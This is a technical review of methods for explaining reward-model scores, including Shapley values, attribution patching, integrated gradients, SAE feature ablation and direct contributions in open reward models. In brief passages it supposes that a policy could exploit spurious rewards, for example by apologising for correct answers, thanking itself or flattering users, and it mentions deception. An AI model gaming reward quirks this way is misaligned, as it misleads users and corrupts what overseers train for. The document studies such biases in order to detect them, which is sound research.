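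Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that a reward model trained only on complete responses may give arbitrary scores to incomplete ones. It could, for instance, score every unfinished response 0 and still fit the preference data perfectly. The theorem is about responses that stop early, but the same reasoning applies to responses with gaps, since the training loss doesn't include their scores either.

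In the example, suppose "apples" alone scored 3.0 instead of 1.2. If the training data never contain "apples" alone, every preference the model learned stays the same, but the Shapley values change from 0.32, 0.62 and 1.17 to 0.02, 0.32 and 1.77.

The theorem describes what could happen, and real networks may well generalise sensibly to incomplete text. LIME did well in the planted-cue tests of Bastings and colleagues, so masked texts can carry useful information, at least for classifiers. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025), a research proposal by one of SCAR's authors, criticises earlier methods for scoring partial sequences outside the reward model's training distribution. It is too optimistic in presenting SCAR as the solution, because SCAR scores partial sequences too, which Cao and colleagues list among its limitations.

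One remedy is to train the reward model on incomplete responses. Rashid and colleagues do this by giving the opening of each response the same label as the whole. Another is to fill the gaps before scoring. Cao and colleagues say that v(S) would ideally be the average score when the policy rewrites the missing units, but they use blanks as a practical approximation. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) instead defines the score of a partial response as that of its best completion. If a fragment has two equally likely completions, scoring 5 and −1, its value is 2 under averaging and 5 under the best-completion rule. So even with perfect scores, the Shapley values depend on how missing words are handled.

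A direct test of faithfulness would replace a phrase with a fluent, neutral one and check whether the score falls by the phrase's Shapley value. Neither Koo and colleagues nor Cao and colleagues report such a test.

### Word order

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *ShapE-GRPO*, argue that Shapley values don't suit the words of a single response, because the formula treats its inputs as an unordered set and reordering words or sentences usually changes the meaning. Their method instead divides a reward among complete suggestions in a list, such as places to visit, where the order doesn't matter. The reward is the rating of the best suggestion, so ratings of 5, 4 and 3 give Shapley values of 2.5, 1.5 and 1.

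The objection seems too strong mathematically. SCAR keeps every visible unit in its original place, so each subset has exactly one score and the formula's axioms hold. The values don't give credit for the order itself. The objection has more force for training, because a policy generates text from left to right. It never generates "apples" before "I like" exists, yet the Shapley value includes the effect of adding "apples" first. Using only the left-to-right order would give 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2 in the example, which also add up to 2.1. That takes only one call per token, but it relies entirely on scores of unfinished responses.

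### Cost in model calls

The table compares the cost of explaining one response, divided either into 300 tokens or into ten phrases.

| Method | 300 tokens | Ten phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 1 forward pass | 1 forward pass |
| Gradient times input | 1 forward, 1 backward | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| IG with 50 steps | 51 forward, 50 backward | 51 forward, 50 backward |
| Removing one unit at a time | 301 forward | 11 forward |
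| Owen values | about 90,000 forward | about 100 forward |
| Exact Shapley values | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ forward | 1,024 forward |

During training, this computation is repeated for every response. On summaries of 53 tokens, SCAR took 48 GPU hours per 1,000 training steps with tokens as units and 7 with phrases. The rewards were similar, though Cao and colleagues had enough compute for only one token-level run to compare. Per GPU hour, the token version learned more slowly than attention-based credit, while the phrase version overtook attention-based credit.

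Running 1,024 forward passes is practical for a single suspicious score. The full table of subset scores is more useful than the Shapley values computed from it, because it shows directly which phrases are redundant and which affect the score only in combination.

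## Finding the features a preference model rewards with integrated gradients and ablation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have tens of thousands of features, so ablating every one of them on thousands of responses would take too long. In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) used gradients to estimate the effect of all 32,000 features in a layer of a preference model, then ablated the 300 with the largest estimates one at a time. They also wrote responses by hand to check what the features represented.

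### Attribution patching as a first-order estimate

Let a be a component's activation on the actual input and a′ the activation that will replace it. Write r(a) for the score as a function of that activation, with later layers recomputed. Activation patching measures the exact effect:

Δ = r(a′) − r(a)

Attribution patching replaces the curve r with its tangent at a:

r(a′) ≈ r(a) + (a′ − a) · ∇r(a)

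The estimated effect is therefore

Δ̂ = (a′ − a) · ∇r(a)

Two forward passes give a and a′ for every component, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. Exact patching instead needs a separate forward pass for each component. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters.

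Ablating an SAE feature is a special case. Feature i adds fᵢdᵢ to the hidden state h, so removing it at one token changes h by −fᵢdᵢ, and the estimated change in the score is

Δ̂ᵢ = −fᵢ dᵢ · ∇ₕ r

The rest of h stays unchanged, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Suppose a feature has an activation of 3 and the score falls by 0.4 for each unit that h moves along dᵢ. The feature then contributes about −1.2 points, so removing it should raise the score by about 1.2. If it's active at several tokens, its estimated total contribution is the sum of the estimates for each token. This method is gradient times input with feature activations as the inputs, and it needs only one gradient vector per token to estimate the contributions of all 32,000 features.

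Removing features also avoids the need to align the two responses in a preference pair. The gradient-based patching methods that *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes all need a second input aligned with the first, and two responses to the same prompt rarely line up token by token.

### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

The tangent poorly estimates the effect of changing an activation when the network is saturated, meaning that a small change has almost no effect but a large one has a substantial effect. Attention often behaves this way. A transformer sets each attention weight by comparing a "query" vector from the position receiving information with a "key" vector from the position supplying it. If only one key changes, its attention weight is the sigmoid σ(z), where z measures how well that key matches the query compared with the other keys.

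Suppose z is 6 and patching the key lowers it to −2. The attention weight σ(z) falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. But the slope of σ at 6 is only 0.0025, so the gradient-based estimate of the drop is 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for every key and query takes less compute than two forward passes.

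Gradient estimates can also fail when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component adds 2.0 points directly but also causes later layers to subtract 1.8, for a total of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, making it −1.98, the estimated total is 0.02, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues reduce this error by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the sizes of the resulting estimates, which takes one backward pass per layer. Of the three neurons whose ranks improved most, two had direct effects more than five times their total effects, as cancellation predicts. The third had no direct effect, so its error must have had another cause.

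These errors can change which components look important. In one example from Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, an attention head in GPT-2 had a true effect of 0.765 and an estimated effect of 0.174. It ranked seventh by true effect but 27th by the estimate. Most of the error, they find, is the next term of the Taylor expansion:

Δ − Δ̂ ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

where δ = a′ − a and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. The curvature in this term was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated, so looking at the component alone won't reveal which estimates are bad.

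Zhang and Wang propose computing the missing term and adding it, but this takes one forward pass and two backward passes per component. Patching a component takes only one forward pass and has no approximation error, so patching or ablation looks like the better choice for a shortlist of components.

### Integrated gradients on internal activations

Integrated gradients (IG) reduces the saturation error by sampling the slope at several points between the replacement and the actual activation. In the attention example, four steps from −2 to 6 give slopes of 0.25, 0.105, 0.018 and 0.002. Multiplying their average, 0.094, by the distance of 8 gives an estimated drop of 0.75, which is much closer to the true drop of 0.88 than the tangent's estimate of 0.02.

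To apply IG inside a network, treat the layers above the SAE as a function of their own. Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, write G(u) for the score when u replaces the activations at one layer and the network recomputes everything after it. IG on G keeps all its usual axioms. With every feature set to zero as the baseline, the contribution of feature i is

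Cᵢ = fᵢ dᵢ · (1/m) Σₖ ∇G(h₀ + (k/m)(h − h₀)), for k = 1, …, m

where h₀ is the hidden state without any of the features. The contributions then add up to approximately G(h) − G(h₀), once they have been summed over tokens. Four steps take four forward and four backward passes for the whole layer.

All the features shrink together on this path, so IG doesn't predict the effect of removing just one. It failed on the two toy rewards for the same reason. A path that removes only one feature would avoid this problem but would take several passes per feature, whereas ablation takes one.

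Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, measured how much the extra steps help on GPT-2 small, a language model with 32,491 connections between components. They used five steps and interpolated the input embeddings, which they found worked about as well as interpolating activations. On each of six tasks, the IG estimates correlated with the true patching effects at above 0.8, and more strongly than the one-step estimates did. But the errors weren't consistently smaller, and IG ranked the full set of connections less accurately. Its advantage in recovering the most important connections was generally limited to the top 50 or so. This is encouraging for a search, which needs accuracy near the top of the list, but it doesn't show that IG improves a list of 300.

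The extra steps in integrated gradients may not matter much for sparse features. Zhang and Wang tested about 2,500 SAE features in each of two layers of GPT-2, and even the one-step estimates had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with the true effects of removing each feature. The linear approximation may work so well because removing one feature usually changes the hidden state only a little. However, a few large effects can dominate a correlation, and predicting a name with GPT-2 is very different from scoring a dialogue with a preference model.

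### The search in a GPT-J preference model

The preference model that Riggs and Brinkmann studied has about 7 billion parameters and is based on GPT-J, an open language model released in 2021. It was trained on Anthropic's HH dataset, which has about 160,000 preference pairs on helpfulness and harmlessness. Brinkmann trained SAEs with about 32,000 features each on six layers (2, 8, 12, 14, 16 and 20), using 125 million tokens of web text and HH dialogues. The SAEs for later layers fitted worse and had features that were harder to interpret, possibly because SAEs assume that hidden states are sums of a few features, which may not be true in those layers.

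Riggs and Brinkmann removed the longest dialogues, scored both responses in every remaining pair, and kept the 2,000 pairs with the largest score gaps, a little over 1% of the total. They ran attribution patching with four IG steps on these pairs and ablated the 300 features with the largest estimated effects. Ablating all 32,000 features would have taken about 100 times as much compute.

To interpret a feature, Riggs read the responses whose scores changed most when he removed it. In one pair, removing a feature for "I don't know" raised the chosen response's score from 4.79 to 6.02. The rejected response's score stayed the same because the feature was inactive there. He then wrote short responses with and without the suspected pattern, along with unrelated ones whose scores the ablation should not change.

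| Pattern | Effect on the score | Features removed | What happened to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Lowers it | 1 | Partly closed |
| Repeating an earlier answer | Lowers it | 2 | Nearly closed in one example, partly over several prompts |
| URLs | Lowers it | 5 | Stayed open |
| "Thank you. No problem!" | Raises it | 4 | Closed for only two of the altered answers |
| "I stand corrected" and "You're right" | Raises it | 3 | Partly closed |

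In the hand-written tests, "I don't know" scored −7.19, lower than a "yo mama" joke. The feature wasn't the only cause of the low score, because the versions with punctuation scored higher. URLs scored even lower than their features could explain. The preference model penalised the "://" after "https" and the slash after ".com", and a response with a made-up link scored below an irrelevant fact about Paris.

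For repeated text, Riggs averaged over five questions and four paraphrases of each answer. The ablation affected exact repeats most, paraphrases slightly and unrelated responses not at all, as expected if the label is right. One of the two features was active on the punctuation after a repeat. The two features' directions had a cosine similarity of 0.14, roughly nine times the value of about 0.016 that is typical for two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

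The "No problem" feature was active only after a "Thank you". Riggs added one or both phrases before or after "France's capital is Paris" and a reworded version of it. The additions raised the score even though the assistant was thanking itself. Admitting a mistake raised the score more, and also raised it on questions about Huckleberry Finn, the largest mammal and the number of planets. A policy trained on this preference model might well learn to apologise for correct answers.

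Ablation tests whether a feature affects the score, while hand-written responses test whether its label is right. Some features labeled as film titles and famous names passed the ablation test, but Riggs couldn't use them to change the scores of hand-written responses. He suspects that they respond to items in a list instead. In earlier work on sparse features in RLHF-trained models, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues had GPT-4 describe each feature, then graded the description by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the feature's activity. They didn't ablate the features, so they tested the labels but not whether the features affected the output.

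### Why ablation left part of the gap

Editing a response changes many features at once, so we shouldn't expect ablating one or a few of them to undo the edit's full effect. Riggs found this with repeated text, where a second feature explained some of the remaining effect. Some of the remainder may also come from the SAE's reconstruction error, which ablation doesn't remove.

It is also unclear which edit corresponds to removing a feature. If a feature responds to exclamation marks, the writer could delete the marks or replace them with full stops, and the preference model may score the two versions differently. The remaining gap is therefore only a rough measure of how much the features leave unexplained.

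The biases are probably real. A commenter on the post counted how often phrases appeared in only one response of a pair in the HH training data.

| Phrase | Only in the preferred response | Only in the rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| "https://" | 199 pairs | 940 pairs |
| "I don't know" | 165 pairs | 230 pairs |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, if nothing else about the responses mattered, odds of 940 to 199 would correspond to a penalty of 1.55 points for a URL, and odds of 230 to 165 to a penalty of 0.33 points for "I don't know". The latter feature was worth 1.23 points in the example above, almost four times as much. The comparison is unfair because that example came from the responses with the largest effects, but it suggests that the preference model may have exaggerated the pattern in its data.

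The same commenter pointed out that the test responses might show only that the preference model handles unfamiliar text badly, and that its scores for ordinary dialogue could depend on more sensible features. Riggs agreed that this was likely for the "Thank you" responses, because as far as he knew the assistant in the HH data never thanks itself and then replies. The validity problem therefore affects the test text as well as the ablation. It matters less if the aim is to find text that a policy could exploit, since a policy can also move away from the HH data during training.

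Another commenter thought the features looked very superficial. Riggs blamed the preference model, which he called "pretty bad". Even on the pairs it had trained on, it scored the chosen response only 1.36 points higher than the rejected one on average. He said he would be very surprised to see the same problems in the preference model behind ChatGPT, though he had no evidence about that model. The results also come from responses of fewer than 100 tokens and include only a few features, chosen because they looked interesting. Many of the other features seemed to reward sensible things, such as staying on topic and correct grammar.

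### Whether reading examples would do as well

One commenter asked whether Riggs and Brinkmann needed an SAE. Someone could instead read high-scoring responses, notice that many say "thank you", add the phrase to a new response and see whether the score goes up. According to the commenter, AI labs already do this and have found strong spurious features, such as answer length.

Riggs replied that features could work better than this approach when one response scores suspiciously higher than another. The researcher can list every feature whose effect differs between the two, which may suggest a cause nobody had noticed. Features also show what else an edit changed. Someone who shortens a response to test for a length bias may also delete its final full stop, and the feature list would show that the punctuation also affected the score. Riggs was less optimistic about searching a whole dataset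 without a hypothesis, because his own search had missed some important features.

This is a reasonable argument for using features, but nobody ran the comparison. Every pattern in the first table is visible to a reader, and counting strings in the training data would reveal the URL bias once someone thought of URLs. The post doesn't describe a length bias, although that was the commenter's example. A fair test would give two teams the same preference model and the same number of hours, provide SAE features to only one team, and compare the biases they find.

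### What the search can still miss

Because ablation is only run on features with large gradient estimates, it catches overestimates, each of which wastes one test, but misses features whose effects were underestimated and so were never tested. Kramár and colleagues recommend the same procedure for language models and warn about the same weakness.

Evidence from language models suggests that large effects are rarely missed this way. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, tested the procedure on models with up to 32 billion parameters and tens of thousands of neurons per layer, with a budget of around 256 exact measurements per layer. On Gemma-2-9B, verifying the components with the largest estimates found nearly all of the ten largest effects on each prompt. They improved the remaining estimates by measuring a small representative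 sample and adding its median error to the estimate for every unmeasured component, which cut the average error on that model by 17 to 26%. The sample has to be representative, because using the errors of the top-ranked components instead made accuracy worse in eight of nine settings. They haven't tried the correction on sparse features.

Kramár and colleagues also describe a way to check for missed components. After verifying the top-ranked components, the researcher patches random subsets of the rest. The researcher then estimates each component's effect by taking the average effect of the subsets that include it and subtracting the average effect of those that don't. A statistical test gives an upper bound on the largest effect among the remaining components. The method assumes that effects roughly add up, but it tests thousands of components in each run. Riggs and Brinkmann could have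 applied it to the 31,700 features in each layer that they never ablated.

Single ablations can also reject features that matter. If two features each make the other redundant, IG can put both on the shortlist, but ablating them one at a time will make both look unimportant. Rare features are also easy to miss. A feature that changes two responses by 3 points each has an average effect of 0.0015 points over the 4,000 responses in the 2,000 pairs, so it would rank very low in any search that averages over them. This is a serious weakness when looking for a reward for something rare, such as a particular kind of deception.

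For a single suspicious response, a researcher can skip integrated gradients and ablate every active feature, because most features are inactive on any given text. If 50 features are active at each of 100 tokens, at most 5,000 per layer can have any effect, and the real number will be smaller because the same features recur. Ablating them one at a time takes at most 5,000 forward passes per layer and misses no individual effect. Testing every pair for redundancy could still take about 12.5 million passes.

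## Direct contributions against activation patching in two open reward models

Each attention layer and MLP in a transformer adds its output to a running total, and the reward head computes the score from that total, so a researcher can split the score among the layers with one forward pass and no gradients. Nadaf wrote reward-lens, an open library that computes this split, and compared the results with activation patching on two 8-billion-parameter reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1. The components that contributed most to the score were mostly not the ones that changed it most when patched.

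### Splitting the score among the layers

Researchers call the running total the residual stream. At the last token, after all the layers, it is

h_final = h_embed + Σₗ (attnₗ + mlpₗ)

where h_embed is the last token's embedding, and attnₗ and mlpₗ are the vectors that layer l's attention and MLP add at that position. If the score were simply w · h_final + b, it would split exactly:

r = w · h_embed + Σₗ (w · attnₗ + w · mlpₗ) + b

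Each term is a direct contribution. Both models have 32 layers, which gives 64 contributions from attention and MLPs and one from the embedding.

The complication is a normalisation step between h_final and the reward head. Llama models use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by σ, the root mean square of its entries, and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. If G is the diagonal matrix of gains and c stands for any of the 65 added vectors, the score is

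r = (1/σ) Σ (Gw) · c + b

*The Hydra Effect* uses this form for language models and holds σ at its value from the actual run. This makes the split exact for that run, but changing any one vector would also change σ.

Nadaf's algebra includes the normalisation in w, but the library projects onto w without it, leaving out both the gains G and the divisor σ. Leaving out σ doesn't change how components rank within one response, because it divides every contribution equally. Leaving out G can change that ranking, and because σ differs between responses, leaving it out can distort comparisons between them. Suppose a component adds 10 along the reward direction in both responses of a pair, and σ is 2 for the chosen response and 2.5 for the rejected one. Its normalised contributions are 5 and 4, so it favours the chosen response by 1 point, but without the normalisation the difference is 0. Nadaf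 calls the inconsistency small and suggests checking that the contributions add up to the model's own score. In general, they can do so only if the projections include the normalisation.

ArmoRM also has no single reward direction, because its head scores 19 objectives and a gating network sets their weights according to the prompt. Nadaf approximates the reward direction with the unweighted average of the 19 objectives' directions. Suppose there were only two objectives, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and one response scored a point higher than the other on the first and a point lower on the second. The weighted score would favour that response by 0.8, but the average would show no preference. Both responses in a preference pair follow the same prompt and therefore get the same weights, so a weighted sum of the 19 directions would give the exact reward direction for that prompt.

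### The depth at which a preference appears

Projecting the residual stream onto w after each layer gives a running score. Nadaf calls this method the Reward Lens, after the logit lens, which does the same with a language model's output matrix. Subtracting the rejected response's running score from the chosen one's shows how the preference builds up through the network. Nadaf records the depth at which this gap first reaches half its final value, from 0 at the start of the network to 1 at the end. The table gives the average depth, with the average size of the final gap in brackets.

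| Quality tested | Pairs | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 200 | 0.90 (6.4) | 0.73 (0.08) |
| Safety | 200 | 0.90 (9.4) | 0.78 (0.10) |
| Correctness | 200 | 0.91 (4.5) | 0.64 (0.02) |
| Verbosity | 95 | 0.93 (5.2) | 0.68 (0.05) |

In Skywork, half the preference appears along w only after about 29 of the 32 layers. But earlier layers may already have computed it and stored it in directions orthogonal to w, in which case the last layers only move it onto w.

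ArmoRM's depths are lower and vary more, with standard deviations of 0.22 to 0.34 against at most 0.13 for Skywork. Nadaf attributes this to ArmoRM's multi-objective design, but at least some of the difference between the models may be noise. The four ArmoRM depths are in the same order as the sizes of the gaps, with the smallest gap appearing earliest. When the final gap is tiny, random variation in an early layer can easily reach half of it, and the measure uses the first crossing even if the gap then shrinks again.

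The direct contributions necessarily agree with the Reward Lens, because the running score is the sum of the contributions so far. Skywork's last MLP was among the ten largest contributors on 199 of the 200 helpfulness pairs, and the two before it were on 196 and 186. ArmoRM's last MLP was in the top ten on at least 192 of 200 pairs for each quality that Nadaf lists, but its other leading components varied more. On safety, for example, MLP 12 ranked second.

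In Skywork, the top-ten lists for different qualities were nearly identical, with overlaps of 0.82 to 1.00, where 1 means the same ten components. Nadaf takes this as a sign that one circuit handles every quality. It also makes the list of little use for explaining a particular response's score. If the last MLP ranks first whether a response is unsafe, wrong or long-winded, a developer can't tell from its rank which of these problems affected the score.

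### Six correlations from single pairs

Nadaf tested the contributions on the first preference pair for each of three qualities. The test copied each of the 64 attention and MLP outputs, one at a time, from the run on the rejected response into the run on the chosen one (noising). The table gives the rank correlation between the size of a component's contribution and the size of its patching effect.

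| Quality | Skywork: correlation (p-value) | ArmoRM: correlation (p-value) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 (0.0002) | −0.282 (0.024) |
| Correctness | −0.255 (0.042) | +0.125 (0.325) |
| Safety | −0.067 (0.598) | +0.075 (0.556) |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Four of the six correlations are negative. Three of these have p-values below 0.05, and neither of the two positive correlations does. Nadaf miscounts them in the text as three negative and two significant, and wrongly describes them as "never positive" on the library's web page.

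On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the largest direct contributions came from the last three MLPs, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points. The largest patching effects came from the first MLP (30.31), the second MLP (11.53) and the first attention layer (6.09). The late MLPs had almost no patching effect. On the correctness pair, attention layers in the middle of the network had the largest patching effects, at 13 to 16 points.

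The p-values provide little evidence about reward models in general. Each one treats the 64 components of a single pair as independent observations, although every component takes the output of earlier ones as input. They can't show whether another pair would give a similar correlation. Even if the components were independent, only the first correlation would remain significant after a standard correction for testing six. Nadaf used about 695 pairs per model to measure contributions and acknowledges that the patching results are for single examples. Patching one pair took about 30 minutes on an A100 GPU, so patching all 695 would have taken about two weeks per model, but 20 pairs per quality would have taken 30 hours.

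The results also depend on the type of correlation. For ArmoRM on correctness, the Pearson correlation was +0.42 (p = 0.0005), but the rank correlation was only +0.125. Nadaf attributes the difference to a few extreme components. Both correlations compare absolute values, so a component counts as consistent even if its direct contribution raises the score and patching shows that the component lowers it.

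### Whether redundant paths explain the mismatch

Nadaf's explanation is that parallel paths make up for a missing late MLP, but nothing can replace the early layers that everything else depends on.

Language models compensate for missing parts. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) replaced one attention head's output at a time with its output on unrelated text, then compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct contribution. If the direct contribution falls by 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, later parts of the network have made up the other 0.3. They found this effect in several model families, but it was partial on average and varied greatly between tokens.

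This can't explain the result for the last MLP, because no attention layer or MLP comes after it. The parallel paths have already added their outputs, or do so without reading from it. Only the final normalisation can respond. If S and S′ are the values of σ before and after the patch, and δ is the change in the component's normalised direct contribution, Rushing and Nanda's formula, applied to a reward score with no constant b, gives

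Δr = (S/S′ − 1) r + (S/S′) δ

Suppose the score is 10 and the patch removes a contribution of 5.6. If S/S′ is 1.02, the score still falls by 5.5. The score would stay at 10 only if S/S′ were about 2.3, which would require the patch to shrink the final hidden state by more than half. That seems unlikely for one layer out of 32, so the near-zero effect of the last MLP probably has another cause.

Compensation is a more plausible explanation for the two MLPs before it. *The Hydra Effect* reports that later layers restore 70% of what is lost in middle layers. At that rate, patching the two MLPs would lower the score by about 0.6 and 0.3 points, which would look negligible next to 30.31.

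Even there, the components that seem to compensate may not be a spare path. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that such components were already working against the one that was removed. They had four language models judge whether statements were true, and varied the strength of the signal in the one or two neurons that mattered most. Of 81 later units, 68 changed their contribution in rough proportion to that signal, and 52 of these pushed against it. If a later MLP in a reward model offset an earlier one in this way, both direct contributions would be correct, but patching the earlier MLP would have little effect because the offset would disappear too.

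Nadaf could have tested for redundancy directly by noising the last several MLPs together. If they back one another up, the joint effect should be much larger than the sum of the separate effects. Denoising would also help, and the library supports it, but Nadaf reports only noising for this comparison.

### Positions and response lengths

Direct contributions describe only the last token, while the library patches activations position by position from the start of the sequence to the end of the shorter response. The prompt is the same in both sequences, so only the response positions change.

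Suppose the chosen response has 200 tokens and the rejected one 150. The patch then replaces a component's output at the first 150 tokens and leaves the last 50 alone, including the last token, from which the reward head computes the score. No attention layer follows the last MLP to carry the change to the last token, so patching that MLP has exactly zero effect on the score, however much the MLP contributes to it. Patching the MLPs just before it is also likely to have little effect, because few attention layers remain to pass on the change.

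If the rejected response is longer, the last token of the chosen response receives an activation from the middle of the rejected one. The model normally computes the score from its activations at the end-of-turn marker, but some of those activations now carry information about an ordinary word.

Nadaf doesn't give the lengths of the responses, so we can't be certain that this caused the near-zero effects. There may be a simpler explanation, because it isn't clear whether the 5.60 is the last MLP's contribution to the chosen response or the difference between its contributions to the two responses. Noising measures a difference, so an MLP that contributed 5.60 to one response and 5.50 to the other should have a small effect.

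The early layers have the opposite problem. The first MLP mostly processes the identity of each word, and patching it over the whole sequence partly replaces the response's text. The original embeddings stay in place, so later layers read a mixture of two words at each position. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a patched run's output typically falls between the two original outputs. But patching the first MLP had an effect of 30.31, nearly five times the average gap of 6.4 between chosen and rejected helpfulness responses. Unless this pair had an exceptionally large gap, the patch probably pushed the score far past the rejected response's, which suggests that the model was reacting to a garbled input.

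The library has a check for activations that lie unusually far from those seen on normal text, but Nadaf reports no results from it here. The check might not have detected the problem, because it tests the copied activation and not the unfamiliar mixture that later layers receive.

Restricting the patches to the last token wouldn't remove the whole mismatch. *The Hydra Effect* measured direct and total effects at the last token in a 7-billion-parameter language model, and early layers still had large total effects and almost no direct effect. The two measures agreed much better in the last layers, as they should when little computation remains. Skywork's mismatch in the last layers is therefore the unusual part of Nadaf's result, and the copying procedure could easily have caused it.

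### Concept vectors added at the last layer

In another of Nadaf's experiments, projections and interventions agree almost perfectly. Nadaf computed a vector for each of six traits by averaging the difference in hidden states between texts with and without the trait. The library measures each vector's cosine similarity with the reward direction, then adds multiples of the vector to the last token's hidden state and records the change in score.

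| Trait | Skywork: cosine with reward direction | Skywork: points per unit added |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 |

The number of points per unit is 2.8 to 3.0 times the cosine for all six. By default, the library adds the vector after the last layer, where only the normalisation and the reward head remain, so the score must change nearly in proportion to the cosine. The intervention therefore mostly repeats the projection's arithmetic. A random vector added at the same place would also give a nearly straight line, although Nadaf reads the straight-line response as a strong sign that the model represents agreement as a linear direction.

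The vectors may also be poor measures of the traits. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, yet both have positive cosines, so the vectors may share something unrelated to either trait. When Nadaf compared hand-written responses instead, Skywork gave lower scores to confident wording, greater length and flattering agreement with a false claim, although the vectors for confidence, verbosity and agreement all point towards higher scores. Nadaf suggests that the model rewards substantive agreement and penalises flattery. That is hard to confirm with only two or three response pairs per trait, but adding a vector at the last layer clearly doesn't predict the effect of the corresponding edit to the text.

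### Why the result doesn't count against integrated gradients

Nadaf concludes that "linear attribution does not predict causal importance". The attribution in question is the direct contribution, which leaves out everything a component does through later layers. Gradients include those effects. If a component outputs c at the last token and later layers respond to it, then, leaving the normalisation aside,

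∇r = w + Jᵀw

where the matrix J describes how the sum of the later outputs changes with c. Direct contributions use only the first term, while integrated gradients (IG) and attribution patching use both.

A network with two MLPs illustrates the difference. Suppose the early MLP writes 1 unit in a direction orthogonal to w on the chosen response, and the late MLP turns it into 2 units along w. On the rejected response, neither writes anything.

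| | Direct contribution | Patching effect | IG on the component's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early MLP | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Late MLP | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The early MLP contributes nothing directly, but the full 2 points depend on it. IG correctly attributes 2 points to it, and so does a single gradient, because the example is linear. The IG column adds up to 4 rather than 2 because the same 2 points pass through both MLPs. This doesn't violate completeness, which applies to all the inputs at one depth.

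The embeddings of a real reward model are an even clearer example. If both responses end with the same end-of-turn marker, the embedding at the last token is identical, so it contributes nothing directly to the gap between their scores before normalisation. But the two inputs differ only in their embeddings at earlier positions, which cause the entire gap. IG applied to all the embeddings attributes the gap to those earlier tokens.

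Depth alone can therefore produce a negative correlation. If direct contributions grow steadily through the network while total effects shrink, the rank correlation will be −1 even if both measurements are perfect. Testing a gradient method's accuracy requires comparing its estimates with the patching effects they are supposed to approximate. Hanna and colleagues made that kind of comparison on GPT-2 small, but Nadaf didn't make one on Skywork or ArmoRM, so IG's accuracy on those models' components remains unknown.

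### A like-for-like comparison

Each kind of attribution needs an intervention that measures the same effect. For direct contributions, this is path patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda describe as letting a patch reach only one chosen target. The researcher would replace a component's output at the last token, hold every later layer's output fixed, and let the change reach only the normalisation and the reward head. The resulting change in reward should closely match the difference in direct contributions, apart from the change in σ. For IG or attribution patching, the researcher would let later layers respond and would use the same two activations, at the same positions, for both the estimate and the patch.

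The responses should have the same number of tokens and differ as little as possible. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends replacing tokens in the prompt, and warns that some other ways of corrupting it may cause abnormal behaviour. Nadaf's page for the library has a suitable pair, "2+2 equals 4." and "2+2 equals 5." With pairs like these, every copied activation comes from the matching position, and the last token is always included.

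The projections should include the final normalisation, and for ArmoRM they should use the exact direction for each prompt. Before running the full comparison, a researcher should patch the last MLP at the last token and check that the effect equals the change in its direct contribution, after accounting for σ. A mismatch would mean a mistake in the code, because no later layer could have caused it.

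The comparison should keep the signs and report correlations separately for early, middle and late layers, so that depth doesn't dominate the result. At Nadaf's speed, 50 pairs would take about 25 GPU hours per model. The difference between a component's full patching effect and its path-patching effect would measure how much later layers amplify or offset it. Noising groups of late MLPs together would show whether any of the offset comes from backup components.

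## Sparse features, probes and neurons as explanations of reward

Splitting a reward model's score among sparse features could be more informative than splitting it among layers, because a feature can have a meaning, such as a refusal or an apology. Knowing which layers contributed most doesn't explain why one response beat another. At the last layer, the split among features takes a few lines of algebra and no gradients.

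### Splitting the score among features

Suppose a researcher trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the vector h that the reward head reads, after the final normalisation. The SAE gives

h = Σ fᵢdᵢ + c + e

where fᵢ and dᵢ are the activation and direction of feature i, c is a constant vector and e is the reconstruction error. Putting this into r = w · h + b gives

r = Σ fᵢ(w · dᵢ) + (w · c + b) + w · e

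If a feature for apologies has an activation of 3 and w · dᵢ is 0.5, it adds 1.5 points to the score, and removing it from h lowers the score by exactly 1.5. The bracket is the same for every response, so it cancels when the two scores in a preference pair are subtracted, but the error term differs between responses and doesn't cancel.

Training an SAE keeps the error e small but doesn't make it orthogonal to w. If h has length 50 and w has length 0.2, an SAE that captures 96% of the squared length of h leaves an e of length 10, which can change the score by up to 2 points. Anyone who uses the formula should therefore report w · e alongside the features.

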